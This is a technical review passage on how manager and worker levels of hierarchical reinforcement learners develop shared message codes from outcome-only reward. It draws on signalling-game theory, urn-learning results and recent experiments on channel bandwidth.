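# Emergent communication in layered learning systems trained only on outcomes

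## Layered learners, messages and outcome-only reward

A layered learner is a learning system with at least two trained levels, one of which steers another. The upper level, the manager, sees or plans more and decides less often. The lower level, the worker, takes the actions. Information has to pass between them, and a designer can either specify a code for these messages or let the two levels develop one in training. The field of emergent communication studies the second case, mostly with agents at the same level. There is less research on managers and workers, and even less on systems whose only training signal is whether the episode ended well.

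In a toy system with two levels, a manager and a worker, a building has four rooms, one at each corner. At the start of every round, a prize is placed at random in one of them. The manager sees which room holds the prize but cannot move. The worker does not see the prize and has time to look into only one room. Before the worker sets off, the manager sends it one of four symbols, 1 to 4, which have no meaning at the outset. At the end of the round, both levels receive a reward of 1 if the worker reached the prize and 0 if not.

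### Learning from a single 1 or 0

In reinforcement learning a program improves by acting and collecting rewards, with no worked examples to copy. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and receives a number. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give the standard goal: to maximise the expected return, the sum of later rewards in which distant ones count for less,

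G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An episode is one complete run, here one round of the game. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The manager's policy consists of sixteen probabilities, four symbols for each of four rooms. The worker's policy gives the probability of each step, depending on where the worker stands and which symbol it received. The manager's rule for choosing symbols and the worker's rule for acting on them together make up the protocol.

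The reward in this game is outcome-only. It arrives once, at the end of an episode, and depends on the result, not on any message or intermediate step. Every term in the sum above is therefore zero except the last. A shaped reward also gives credit for progress along the way, such as getting closer to the prize.

Policy gradient methods turn such a reward into learning by making choices more likely when a good result followed them. Let m be the symbol, R the final reward and b the average reward so far. After each episode the two levels adjust their parameters in proportion to

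manager: (R − b) × ∇ log π(m | room)

worker: (R − b) × the sum over all steps of ∇ log π(action | position, m)

where π is the policy of the level in question and ∇ log π is the change in parameters that makes the choice just taken more probable. Early in training the worker succeeds about one time in four, so b is about 0.25. Suppose the prize is in the north-east room, the manager sends 3 and the worker happens to walk north-east. Then R − b is 0.75, and both "send 3 for north-east" and "go north-east on 3" become more likely. If the worker walks south-west instead, R − b is −0.25 and every choice in the episode becomes a little less likely, including a symbol that was as good as any other and a lot of competent walking.

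This is the problem of credit assignment, which means finding out which decisions in a long sequence account for the result. Messages make it harder because the same number R multiplies both updates, so a low R could mean either that the sender chose a bad symbol or that the receiver misread a good one. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a useful message brings a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly, and that otherwise training discourages the sender from sending it again. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) likewise says that protocols of this kind often need so much experience because the learning signal is sparse and noisy. The pair may also settle for pooling, in which the sender uses the same symbol for rooms that call for different walks. The theory of such games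 addresses when this happens.

### What the channel is for, and how much it holds

The manager has something to send only because the worker sees just part of the situation, which is called partial observation. *Learning What to Say and How Precisely* (2025) uses a formal model in which the environment has one global state and each agent must choose its action from a private, partial observation of it. Foerster and colleagues hold that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each sees too little. In their setting, a message affects the environment and the reward only through what the receiver does next.

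A message loses its value if the same information reaches the receiver by another route, called a side channel. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) reports this effect in two simulated e-puck robots, small wheeled machines that shared a one-bit signal and could detect a food zone only by driving over it. The experimenters used artificial evolution instead of gradients. When the information in the signal became available through another channel, the signal disappeared.

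Bandwidth is the most information a channel can carry per decision. A choice among K symbols can carry up to log₂ K bits, so the four symbols in the example can carry 2 bits, just enough to name one of four rooms. With only two symbols, the manager would have 1 bit and would have to pool rooms under the same symbol, and the best success rate would fall to one half. Channels this narrow also occur outside toy problems. *RAVEN* (2026), which proposes a method for them, lists radio links, acoustic modems and the message budget of a large team as examples.

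In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) ran a simulated experiment close to the four-room game. An aerial observer sees which of four sectors holds a goal, and a ground vehicle must drive there but cannot sense the goal from more than 0.7 metres away. Their learned channels have 2, 4, 8 or 16 codes, which gives 1, 2, 3 or 4 bits per decision. They count bits from the channel's design rather than from the messages sent, because counting sent messages would make a sender that had collapsed into repeating one code look efficient.

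"Per decision" matters in that definition because a channel's total capacity also depends on the number of decisions in an episode. The toy manager sends one symbol per episode, or 2 bits in all. An episode in the driving task lasts up to 160 decisions, so a channel with the same width per decision can carry up to 320 bits. Its symbols could therefore work as running corrections to the steering instead of naming a place. Chauhan and Bera found a mixture of the two, in which the code tracked the direction the vehicle had to turn about as well as it tracked the goal sector.

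### A vertical channel

The observer and the vehicle have unequal information but count as agents at the same level. Both choose actions 40 times a second, and the message is one more input to the vehicle's policy. A channel between a manager and a worker differs in time scale, and often also in how information is divided between the agents and how much the message determines the action.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds, so a 30-second mission contains 1000 elementary decisions. A manager that chose a new course every hundred steps would make only ten. Credit for the final result then has to be divided among just ten upper-level choices, which is a large part of the appeal of hierarchies. However, each message has to stay useful for a hundred steps while the worker's surroundings change. It also has to stay useful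 as the worker itself changes. Klissarov and colleagues note that the lower level keeps learning, so the same upper-level choice may lead to different behaviour later in training.

In the four-room game, the higher level has information that the lower level lacks, but this need not be so in every layered system. Feudal reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993, gives managers a coarse summary and leaves the details to the workers. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) presents its best-known neural version, in which one perception module feeds both levels, so both start from the same observation. The message there carries a decision about where to go rather than a hidden fact, so an outsider who searched it for facts about the world might be looking for the wrong thing.

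The easiest difference to overlook is how much power a message has over the action. Unlike a receiver listening to a peer, a worker often cannot learn to ignore its manager, because the designer has made the worker's action depend directly on the manager's message. In the options framework, a common formalism for hierarchies, the upper policy picks an option, which is a sub-policy with rules for where it may start and when it stops. That sub-policy then controls the actions until it ends. Vezhnevets and colleagues multiply the manager's goal into the worker's action probabilities through a linear map with no constant term, so that the worker cannot learn to cancel it. In designs like these, a message will always change behaviour, so a change in behaviour is not evidence that the two levels share a useful code.

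### Three sources of meaning

A designer can fix a symbol's meaning in advance, for example by making symbol 3 stand for the north-east room. Chauhan and Bera use an engineered sender of this kind for comparison, in which a script emits the sector's symbol and only the receiver learns. The sender and receiver communicate, and the receiver learns its half of the protocol, but the code is not emergent because the designer chose it.

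The second source is a subgoal reward, an extra payment to the worker for doing what the manager's message asks. In the four-room game the designer might pay the worker a small bonus for entering the room that the symbol names, whether or not the prize is there. To pay that bonus the designer needs a rule for deciding when a symbol has been obeyed, and that rule fixes what the symbol means. Vezhnevets and colleagues do this with continuous goals. Each goal is a direction in an internal space of states, and the worker's bonus is

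r = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1 to c

that is, the average agreement between the direction g in which the manager pointed and the direction in which the state s then moved, over the last c steps (ten in their experiments). The worker maximises the environment's reward plus a weighted share of this bonus. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the principle to several layers and trains each on a reward of its own, tied to the goals that come down from above. These systems do discover something, namely which goals are worth setting. What it is to fulfil a goal they receive from the designer.

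In the third case, only the outcome shapes the message, and this is the only case that counts as emergence in the strict sense. The usual definitions are looser. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) requires only that communication develop through interaction without explicit pre-programming. Chauhan and Bera require learning to start from random parameters and arrive at a protocol the receiver can act on. Their definition is stricter about the starting point but doesn't specify the reward.

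It is debatable whether a message shaped only by outcomes has a meaning. Vezhnevets and colleagues decided against training their whole system on the task reward, with the worker's gradients shaping the goals, because this would deprive the goals of "any semantic meaning" and leave them as internal variables. They seem right that such training does not guarantee meaningful goals, but an internal variable may still track the prize room, and one can measure whether it does.

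Reward can link a message only to behaviour that the receiver tries. *Latent Telepathy* (2026) reports a robot navigator that was meant to use a message to choose between two corridors. With exploration noise close to the trained level, the navigator entered the alternative corridor in 0 of 128 episodes, so no reward ever linked the message to that choice. The experimenters then replaced the learned message with an oracle bit. Flipping the bit changed the robot's sideways motion markedly and cut success from 1.00 to 0.41, so the robot had come to use the bit, but it still took its usual corridor every time. Similarly, a worker that never tries the south-west room cannot learn a symbol for it, however consistently the manager sends one.

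### Discrete symbols and continuous vectors

A continuous message is a list of real numbers, and a discrete message is a choice from a finite set. The difference matters for training as well as for counting bits. If the manager sent a real number, a slight change in it would slightly change the worker's action probabilities, and calculus would give the direction in which to adjust the number. Such a channel is differentiable, so the receiver's error gradient can flow back through it to the sender. Discrete symbols provide no such gradient because there are no values between, for example, symbols 2 and 3.

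One approach drops the gradient and treats sending a message as an action like any other, learned from reward alone, as the toy manager does. The other approaches backpropagate an approximate gradient.

In straight-through estimation, the sender picks one symbol, and the receiver gets only that symbol. During backpropagation, the training program treats the pick as if it were differentiable and passes the receiver's gradient back to the sender's scores.

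In vector quantization, the sender produces a vector and the channel replaces it with the nearest entry in a small learned codebook. The entry's index is the symbol. Training copies the gradient at the chosen entry directly to the sender's vector, and an extra loss term pulls the vector and the entry towards each other.

Foerster and colleagues instead let their agents exchange noisy real-valued messages during training and converted them to 0 or 1 in use. All of these methods give the sender more information than the outcome alone, because the gradient indicates how each part of the message should have differed. The reward can still depend only on the outcome, but the sender also learns from gradients passed back through the receiver. When a gradient is approximate, it can point in the wrong direction. *RAVEN* identifies this bias as what limits methods that train sender and receiver end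 to end through a discrete channel.

### How to tell whether a code exists

The most direct test compares a system's success rate with that of the same system trained without a usable channel. In the four-room game this silence baseline is one in four, and any success above it comes from the message. Baselines in real experiments need more care. Chauhan and Bera's silent vehicle scored 0.000 because every step carried a penalty of 0.004, and the vehicle learned to stand still to minimise its loss. A hand-written driver that always headed for one sector succeeded 24.2 per cent of the time, and Chauhan and Bera measure the gains on this task against that figure.

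A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen fact, such as the prize room, from the message. Its accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. In the driving task, a probe identified the goal sector correctly 53.5 per cent of the time, against 44.5 per cent for the constant guess, although the vehicles that used these messages reached the goal in about 98 per cent of episodes. Probing also tests only the sender's half of the protocol, since a manager could name the correct room in every message while the worker ignores the messages. Peters and colleagues therefore distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender observes, from positive listening, where the receiver processes them.

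Topographic similarity measures how far similar situations get similar messages. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) follows Brighton and Kirby in defining it as the correlation between how far apart two meanings are and how far apart their signals are. The measure is no use with four single symbols, because any two of them differ equally. If the manager instead sent two binary digits, one for north or south and one for east or west, neighbouring rooms would differ in one digit and opposite corners in two, and the similarity would be perfect. Shuffling which message stands for which room could destroy that order without reducing the number of prizes the worker wins.

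Cross-play pairs a sender from one training run with a receiver from another. The four-room game has 24 perfect codes, one for each way of matching four symbols to four rooms, and outcome-only reward favors none of them. A sender and receiver that always succeed with their own training partners may therefore fail with each other. Chauhan and Bera tested all 600 cross-play pairings of 25 runs, and success fell from 0.980 to 0.144.

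### Three conditions for placing a study

How relevant a study is to layered learners with outcome-only reward depends on whether its system has a hierarchy, whether the only reward is for the final outcome, and how many bits the channel can carry. The systems described so far differ on all three.

| System | Hierarchy | Reward | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-room game | Manager and worker | 1 or 0 at the end | 2 bits, once per episode |
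| Chauhan and Bera, driving task | None, two peers | Shaped: 1.0 for success, 0.35 per metre of progress, minus 0.004 per step | 2 bits per decision in the main comparison |
| *The value of information and the emergence of communication* | None, two peers | Time spent over the food, nothing for approaching or signalling | 1 bit |
| Vezhnevets and colleagues | Manager and worker | Environment reward plus subgoal reward | Continuous vector, no set limit in bits |
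| Option-critic, as Klissarov and colleagues describe it | Upper policy and options | Environment reward alone | One choice from a set of options |

The word "hierarchical" in a paper's title doesn't tell readers what kind of hierarchy the paper studies. *HiComm* (2026) observes that earlier methods described as hierarchical place the hierarchy in the grouping of agents, in attention, in message routing or in the stack of policies. *HiComm* itself uses the word for the structure of the message. Here, a system counts as layered if one trained level steers another.

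The reward is harder to check, because shaping terms are often in appendices. Chauhan and Bera's per-metre reward does not directly depend on messages, so it does not fix their meaning as a subgoal reward would. It still helps learning, because a symbol that turns the vehicle the right way earns reward within moments, not only at the goal. Option-critic learns its sub-policies from the environment's reward, without subgoal rewards. It seems to be the existing work closest to the four-room game, but it meets the outcome-only condition only on tasks where the environment gives no reward before the end.

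The bits in a message are easy to count when it comes from a codebook, but hard to count for most other channels. A vector of sixteen 32-bit numbers could hold 512 bits, though noise and training will leave far fewer in use. Counting is harder still when a language model assigns subtasks to other models in ordinary text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no principled account, in the work it surveyed, of which bits such a coordinating model should exchange with the models below it.

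## When reward alone leads two learners to a shared code, in theory

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model of this problem in 1969. In his signalling game, a sender sees a randomly chosen state and picks a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has one right act, and both players get the same payoff if the receiver picks it and nothing otherwise. The signals have no meaning at the outset, and the players cannot confer. The four-room game fits this model, with four states, four signals and four acts, if the worker's whole walk counts as a single act, "go to room s". In that form, the reward depends only on the outcome and the channel holds 2 bits, but the manager is an ordinary sender, so the basic model has no hierarchy.

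An equilibrium is a pair of rules where neither player can do better by changing only its own rule. The best equilibria are signalling systems, in which every state has its own signal and the receiver answers each signal with the right act, so the pair always succeeds. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender's signals do not depend on the state and the receiver's acts do not depend on the signal. In a partial pooling equilibrium, some states share a signal while others have their own.

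### Why the starting point is flat

Let σ(m|s) be the probability that the manager sends symbol m when the prize is in room s, and ρ(s|m) the probability that the worker goes to room s on symbol m. The four rooms are equally likely, so the expected reward per round is

J = (1/4) Σ_s Σ_m σ(m|s) ρ(s|m)

*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) defines the payoff of a pair of rules as the same double sum, without the factor 1/4.

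Suppose that the worker ignores the message. Then ρ(s|m) is the same number r(s) for every symbol, and

J = (1/4) Σ_s r(s) Σ_m σ(m|s) = (1/4) Σ_s r(s) = 1/4

because the manager's probabilities add up to 1 for each room, and so do the worker's over the rooms. Whatever the manager does, the pair succeeds one time in four. The reverse also holds. If the manager sends symbol m with the same probability p(m) in every room, then

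J = (1/4) Σ_m p(m) Σ_s ρ(s|m) = 1/4

whatever the worker does.

The derivative of J with respect to σ(m|s) is ρ(s|m)/4. When the worker ignores messages, this value is the same for all four symbols, so the manager gains nothing by moving probability from one symbol to another, and its gradient is zero. The derivative with respect to ρ(s|m) is σ(m|s)/4, which is the same for all four rooms when the manager ignores the room, so the worker's gradient is zero too. An untrained pair that chooses at random meets both conditions, so its updates average to zero.

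This flat point is not a maximum, though. Suppose that the manager leans slightly towards one of the perfect codes, sending the code's symbol with probability 1/4 + ε and each of the others with probability 1/4 − ε/3, and that the worker leans towards the same code by δ. Then

J = 1/4 + (4/3)εδ

The gain is a product, so it is zero if either player has no leaning. With ε and δ both at 0.03, the success rate rises only from 25 to 25.12 per cent; with both at 0.3, it rises to 37 per cent. If the worker leans away from the manager's code, δ is negative and the pair does worse than chance. The randomness of single episodes gets learning started. One lucky success shifts both rules towards the same pairing, after which the gradients are no longer zero.

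Few of the possible codes are perfect. A manager that always sends the same symbol for the same room has 4⁴ = 256 possible rules, and a worker that always goes to the same room on the same symbol also has 256, which makes 65,536 pairs. Only 24 of these pairs, about one in 2,700, are perfect codes that always succeed.

### A code that succeeds three times in four

Learning can also leave the flat point and still stop short. The following pair of rules uses all four symbols.

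| Prize room | Manager sends | Worker goes to | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-east | 1 or 2, half the time each | North-east on either | 1 |
| North-west | 4 | North-west | 1 |
| South-east | 3 | South-east or south-west, half the time each | 1/2 |
| South-west | 3 | South-east or south-west, half the time each | 1/2 |

Here J = (1/4)(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 3/4. Symbols 1 and 2 are synonyms, and symbol 3 is a bottleneck that two rooms share.

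The manager cannot improve on this alone. It already succeeds every time in the two northern rooms, and for the southern rooms it has no better choice than symbol 3, the only symbol that ever sends the worker south. The worker cannot improve alone either. Symbols 1, 2 and 4 each come from a single room, and the worker already goes to that room. Symbol 3 is equally likely to come from either southern room, so any guess between them is right half the time.

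The obvious repair is to give symbol 2 to the south-west room, but that takes a change on both sides. Suppose that the manager sends 2 instead of 3 for the south-west room with probability u, and that the worker goes south-west on 2 with probability v. Then

J = 3/4 + (1/4)(uv − u/2 − v/2)

and for u and v between 0 and 1 this never exceeds 3/4. A cheaper route does exist. The manager can first stop using symbol 2 for the north-east room, at no cost, since symbol 1 does the same job. After that the worker's response to 2 no longer matters and can drift. Once the worker would go south-west on 2 more than half the time, the manager gains by sending it. The reward doesn't rise during the first two of these steps, so only random drift can take a pair through them.

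### What learners do in these games

The best-studied learning rule for signalling games uses urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on it. The receiver has one urn for each signal, starting with one ball for each act, and chooses its act by drawing from the urn for the signal it received. Both players then put back the ball they drew and, if they succeeded, add another of the same kind. The probability of a choice is therefore proportional to the reward it has earned so far.

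For two states and two signals, learning always succeeds in the long run. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, prove that the share of successful rounds tends to 1 with probability 1, and that each of the two possible codes emerges half the time. Their proof follows a single quantity,

Q = x_1A x_2B − x_1B x_2A

where x_1A is the share of the sender's balls that are in the urn for state 1 and carry signal A, and so on. Q is zero exactly when the sender uses the signals in the same proportions in both states. Away from zero, Q on average grows in whichever direction it already points, and chance keeps the process from staying at zero. The pair thus amplifies any slight correlation between state and signal, as the product εδ suggests. In Skyrms's *Signals* (2010), the same holds for a model of evolution in place of learning: with equally likely states, every equilibrium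 of the simplest game except the signalling systems is unstable.

With more states, the guarantee no longer holds. Hu and colleagues prove that the expected payoff still rises on average and settles, but not necessarily at the best value. Lines drawn from each room to every symbol that stays in use for it divide the rooms and symbols into connected groups. Any code in which each group contains only one room or only one symbol has a positive probability of being the end result. By their payoff formula, the success rate of such a code is the number of groups divided by the number of rooms. The code in the table above has three groups (north-east with 1 and 2, the two southern rooms with 3, north-west with 4), so urn learners can end there permanently.

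The theorem doesn't give the size of these probabilities. Barrett's *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (2006) estimated them by simulating urn learners for a million plays per run and counting a run as a failure if fewer than 80 per cent of its plays had succeeded. The failure rate was 9.6 per cent with three states and three signals, 21.9 per cent with four of each, and 59.4 per cent with eight. The failed four-state runs approached a success rate of about 3/4. More practice hardly helped, as 19 of 100 runs still failed after a hundred million plays.

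Barrett never saw a final success rate of one half in his four-state runs, although the 2011 theorem allows it, for instance when one state has three signals to itself and the other three states share the fourth. He conjectured that urn learners with at least as many signals as states never end below one half. Strictly speaking, the later theorem refutes this, because with eight states and eight signals, one state could have seven signals while the other seven states shared one, and that code would succeed only a quarter of the time. Judging by the simulations, such an outcome must be very rare.

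Small changes to the four-state game altered the failure rate considerably.

| Symbols | Balls added after success | Balls removed after failure | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 21.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 24.0% |

The rows with five and six symbols are based on 200 runs each, and the others on 1,000. Spare symbols help because each one is another chance to cover a room the code has missed. Punishment helps by undoing early habits, unless it is so heavy that it also undoes good ones. This benefit in the urn model may not carry over to the policy gradient rule. That rule also makes choices less likely after a failure, but subtracting the average reward b leaves the expected update unchanged and reduces only its noise.

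Perfect signalling is harder to reach when some states are more likely than others. In Barrett's three-state game, 92 of 100 runs reached it when the states were equally likely, 12 when one state came up 60 per cent of the time, and none when it came up 80 per cent of the time. Argiento and colleagues report from simulations that even with two states, the receiver may end up ignoring the signal and always choosing the act that suits the more common state. A manager faces the same problem when its worker nearly always finds the prize in one room.

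### A worker that often misses its goal

So far the worker has gone wherever it intended to go. In a hierarchy the lower level has to carry out the message over many steps, and early in training it does so badly. Suppose that the worker reaches the room it intends with probability q and otherwise wanders into one of the four at random. The expected reward becomes

J_q = 1/4 + q(J − 1/4)

Now take a worker that already understands the code, and compare a right message with a wrong one.

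| q | Reward after a right message | Reward after a wrong message | Difference | Trials of each before the difference equals two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.2875 | 0.2375 | 0.05 | about 620 |

The difference shrinks in proportion to q, and the number of trials needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/q² when q is small. At q = 0.05, a perfect code earns 0.2875 per episode and the partial-pooling code earns 0.275, so even an outside observer would need many episodes to tell them apart. Near the flat point, the gain from two matching leanings is now (4/3)qεδ, which is very small because q, ε and δ are all small.

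The worker has the same difficulty in the other direction. The derivative of J_q with respect to q is J − 1/4, which is zero as long as no code exists. In this model, getting better at reaching an intended room does not raise the expected reward until the messages are informative, and informative messages raise it only a little until the worker can reach rooms. This result depends on what happens when the worker misses its goal. If it then reaches no room at all, the expected reward is qJ, and learning to reach rooms raises the reward even without a code, because any room holds the prize one time in four. A subgoal reward, which rewards the worker for following the message, removes the worker's dependence on an existing code altogether.

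### At most one bit per episode

A final reward of 1 or 0 conveys at most 1 bit. Suppose the manager picks one of the 24 perfect codes at random and keeps to it, and the worker has to find out which. Identifying it takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, so the worker needs at least five episodes.

A worker with a perfect memory could come close to that. On an unfamiliar symbol, it would try only the rooms it had not yet ruled out. It would need an average of 2.25 informative attempts to learn the first symbol, 1.67 for the second and 1 for the third, after which it would know the fourth. The total is 4.9 attempts, not counting episodes that repeat a familiar symbol. Urn learners are far slower. After 1,000 plays, 95.1 per cent of Barrett's four-state runs still had a cumulative success rate below 80 per cent.

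The bound is far below what real learners need for several reasons. The reward carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely, and at a success rate of one in four it carries 0.81 bits. When the worker is unreliable, most of that is noise. At q = 0.05, an episode reveals only about 0.0018 bits about whether the worker guessed the code correctly, and at that rate 4.6 bits take some 2,600 episodes. The manager is usually learning too, so the code may change while the worker is learning it. Finally, the bound counts only the information needed to identify the code, but the worker also has to learn every step of its walk from the same reward.

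### Signalling games with an upper level

Some signalling games do have an upper level that learns. Barrett, Skyrms and Cochran (2018), in *Hierarchical Models for the Evolution of Compositional Language*, present three, each with the same five agents, all of which learn with urns. The state is a black or white dog or cat, and a separate context determines whether the receiver must get the colour, the animal or both right. Two basic senders have two signals each. An executive sender sees only the context and decides whether one or both basic senders send a signal. A basic receiver draws a colour and an animal from the urn for the signals it got. An executive receiver sees only which basic senders sent a signal and decides whether to act on the colour, the animal or both.

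The executives switch the others on and off. Because the executive receiver never sees the context, the choice of speaker also becomes a signal about it, with three possible values. Combined with the basic signals, these values give eight distinct messages, or 3 bits, for the eight possible acts.

In the first game each basic sender sees only one property, which fixes its role in advance, and about 97 per cent of runs reached a fully efficient code. In the second game both basic senders see the whole state and have to divide the work between them, and 73.6 per cent of runs were nearly perfect. About 11 per cent got stuck in a code in which one sender signalled the colour while the other used one signal for "white dog or black cat" and another for "white cat or black dog". The two signals together identify the state, but when the context calls for the animal alone, neither sender can supply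 it and the pair has to guess. The overall success rate is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83. Such a code would also mislead an outsider, because a probe for colour or for animal would score no better than chance on the second sender's signal, even though that signal identifies the animal once the colour is known.

Neither of these games has a purely outcome-only reward. A round counts as a success only if the receiver acts correctly and the senders have sent no more signals than the context requires. The third game drops this rule and charges for each signal instead. Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms (2020), in *On the Evolution of Compositional Language*, report that with a payoff of 1.5 in the simple contexts and 2 in the complex one, the share of runs with nearly perfect, efficient signalling depended heavily on the charge:

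| Cost per signal | Runs with nearly perfect, efficient signalling |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.5% |
| 0.3 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 26% |

They conclude that the cost drives the system towards separate, reusable terms. But the measure requires economical signals as well as correct acts, so the low figure at 0.1 may reflect many runs in which the receiver acted correctly on superfluous signals. Besides discouraging extra signals, the cost removes balls after every failure, and that kind of punishment reduced partial pooling in the flat game too. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

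These models show that upper and lower levels can learn their roles together from a shared reward through a 3-bit channel, provided that the reward also covers the use of signals, so they meet two of the three conditions. The lower level also avoids the difficulty of an unreliable worker, because every decision an executive makes takes effect immediately and without error.

### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

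The algebra of J applies beyond urns, to any manager and worker whose behaviour amounts to a table of probabilities, including two neural networks. If the worker ignores messages, the manager's gradient is zero however many parameters the manager has. A differentiable channel does not change this, since the gradient passed back through such a worker is also zero. The partial-pooling code is still an equilibrium for networks.

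The convergence theorems may not apply to networks, because their proofs rely on features of urn learning that networks lack. As an urn fills, each new ball changes the proportions less, so the process settles. Network training often keeps the step size roughly constant, so a network may go on drifting where an urn learner would stop. This drift could free it from partial pooling or take it out of a good code. A network can also make an action so improbable that it effectively stops trying it, whereas an urn always keeps at least one ball of every kind.

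Each room has its own urn, so an update for one room doesn't affect the others. In a network the rooms share parameters, so an update for the north-east room also changes what the manager sends for the north-west. This can speed up learning if similar rooms call for similar walks, but it can push two rooms towards the same symbol if they call for different walks. The receivers in the hierarchical games also can't apply what they learn in one case to another, because they have a separate urn for every complete pair of signals. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes receivers that learn from the individual parts of a message. Researchers still dispute whether signalling games can produce messages with meaningful parts at all, and LaCroix (2025) argues in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* that syntax alone cannot produce them.

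Hu and colleagues also assume that all states are equally likely and that each has exactly one right act, which the receiver performs by making a single choice. In a reinforcement learning task, the situations a manager meets depend on what the worker has just done, so their frequencies are unequal and change during training. Barrett's skewed three-state games suggest that unequal frequencies favour pooling. The right act in such a task is a long sequence of steps, and many different sequences may reach the same room. No theorem in this group covers a worker that must learn both the sequences and the code from the same final reward.

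## What a message of a few bits should carry, in theory

In the four-room game, the manager sees only which room holds the prize, so it has nothing else to send. Most managers see far more than their channel can carry, so the code has to leave something out. Several lines of theory agree that when a message is limited to a few bits, it should describe what the receiver should do differently rather than what the sender sees.

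### Four directions and two colours

Suppose the prize lies north, east, south or west of the worker and is either red or blue. All eight combinations are equally likely, and the reward is 1 if the worker walks towards the prize and 0 if not, whatever the colour. The manager sees 3 bits and can send one of four symbols, which is 2 bits.

One code gives each direction its own symbol, and the worker always succeeds. Another uses one bit for the colour and the other for whether the prize lies on the north-south or the east-west axis. The worker then knows the colour but has to guess between two directions, so it succeeds half the time. No code that uses all four symbols can do worse than this, because each symbol covers at least one of the eight combinations and the worker can always get that one right.

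The two codes preserve the manager's observation equally well and differ only in the reward they earn. Both leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the combination, so an outsider who knew the code and had to name the full combination would be right half the time with either. Training a manager to let someone reconstruct its observation therefore does not favour the code that wins every round. If the colour filled most of a camera image, such training might well favour the other code.

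*Task-Effective Compression of Observations for the Centralized Control of a Multi-agent System* (Mostaani, Vu and colleagues, 2023) turns the same idea into a design method for agents that report to a central controller. The method first solves the task as if the channel had no limit, then assigns one message to all states with the same optimal action. The paper proves that this loses no reward when a single sender sees the whole state and has at least as many symbols as there are actions. In the test task, two agents move on a grid of 64 cells, and each has five possible moves. A sender that saw both agents would need 12 bits to report their positions, but only 25 symbols, or about 4.6 bits, to specify any pair of moves. The reward comes only when an agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode, so this work meets both the outcome-only and narrow-channel conditions. However, the code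 is not emergent, because it comes from a clustering step that the designers added.

When there are fewer symbols than actions, some actions have to share a symbol. The best grouping depends on how much each action is worth in each state, which a list of optimal actions does not show. For example, if a worker that finds a room empty sometimes has time to look next door, neighbouring rooms should share a symbol and rooms in opposite corners should not.

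### The receiver's advantage

In a September 2026 preprint, Chauhan and Bera give a more general form of the principle in three theorems. They disclose that a language model helped with the proofs. They checked the theorems by exact enumeration on small problems, which supports the results for those problems but cannot establish them in general. The theorems concern two agents at the same level, one of which sees something the other cannot, connected by a channel of R bits per decision. They allow any bounded reward, including one based only on outcomes, and describe the best possible protocol, whether or not a learner would find it.

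The first theorem uses the notion of advantage, which is how much more reward an action brings, on average, than the receiver's usual behaviour in the same situation. What the sender knows can matter to the receiver in two ways. It may bear on what the receiver has privately seen, and it may change how much each response would earn from then on, after the cost of later messages. Chauhan and Bera combine the two in a statistic Ψ and prove that at an optimum

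I(H; M | Ψ, U) = 0

where H is the sender's history, M the message, U any randomness that both agents share, and I the information in bits that two quantities carry about each other once the quantities after the bar are known. In other words, the message contains nothing about the sender's history beyond Ψ. In the example above, Ψ is simply the direction.

The proof replaces the manager's choice between equivalent symbols with a random one. Suppose the manager has two symbols for north and uses one for red prizes and the other for blue. If a coin toss chooses the symbol instead, the worker still walks north and the reward stays the same, but the messages carry less information about what the manager saw. A code that can lose information without lowering the reward was not making the best use of the limited information it could carry.

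This argument applies only when the bit limit restricts what the message can carry at that step. If there is spare capacity, the message can include the colour without displacing anything useful, and an optimal message may well do so. Chauhan and Bera also assume finite sets of states, actions and messages, a protocol that both agents know, and delivery within the same step. Part of the theorem also requires every agent to hear every message. This is automatically true with one manager and one worker, but not when a manager sends private messages to several workers.

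It follows that reconstructing the state wastes capacity. In the family of small problems that Chauhan and Bera enumerated, the best code scored 1.0, and the code that best reconstructed the state scored 0.9064. Communication added only 0.20 in this family, so the state-reconstructing code lost 0.0936/0.20, or 47 per cent, of the possible gain. It needed roughly twice the rate to make up the loss. Chauhan and Bera stress that the figure depends on the family's parameters. By the same measure, the colour code above loses two thirds of the possible gain, because communication can raise success from 0.25 to 1 and this code raises it only to 0.5.

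The scrambling argument shows that a wasteful code could use fewer bits, but not that the saved bits can always be used to increase reward. In the colour example they can, because dropping the colour frees exactly the one bit required to send the direction. With a fixed set of symbols, saving a third of a bit might not increase reward at all.

### How losses add up over an episode

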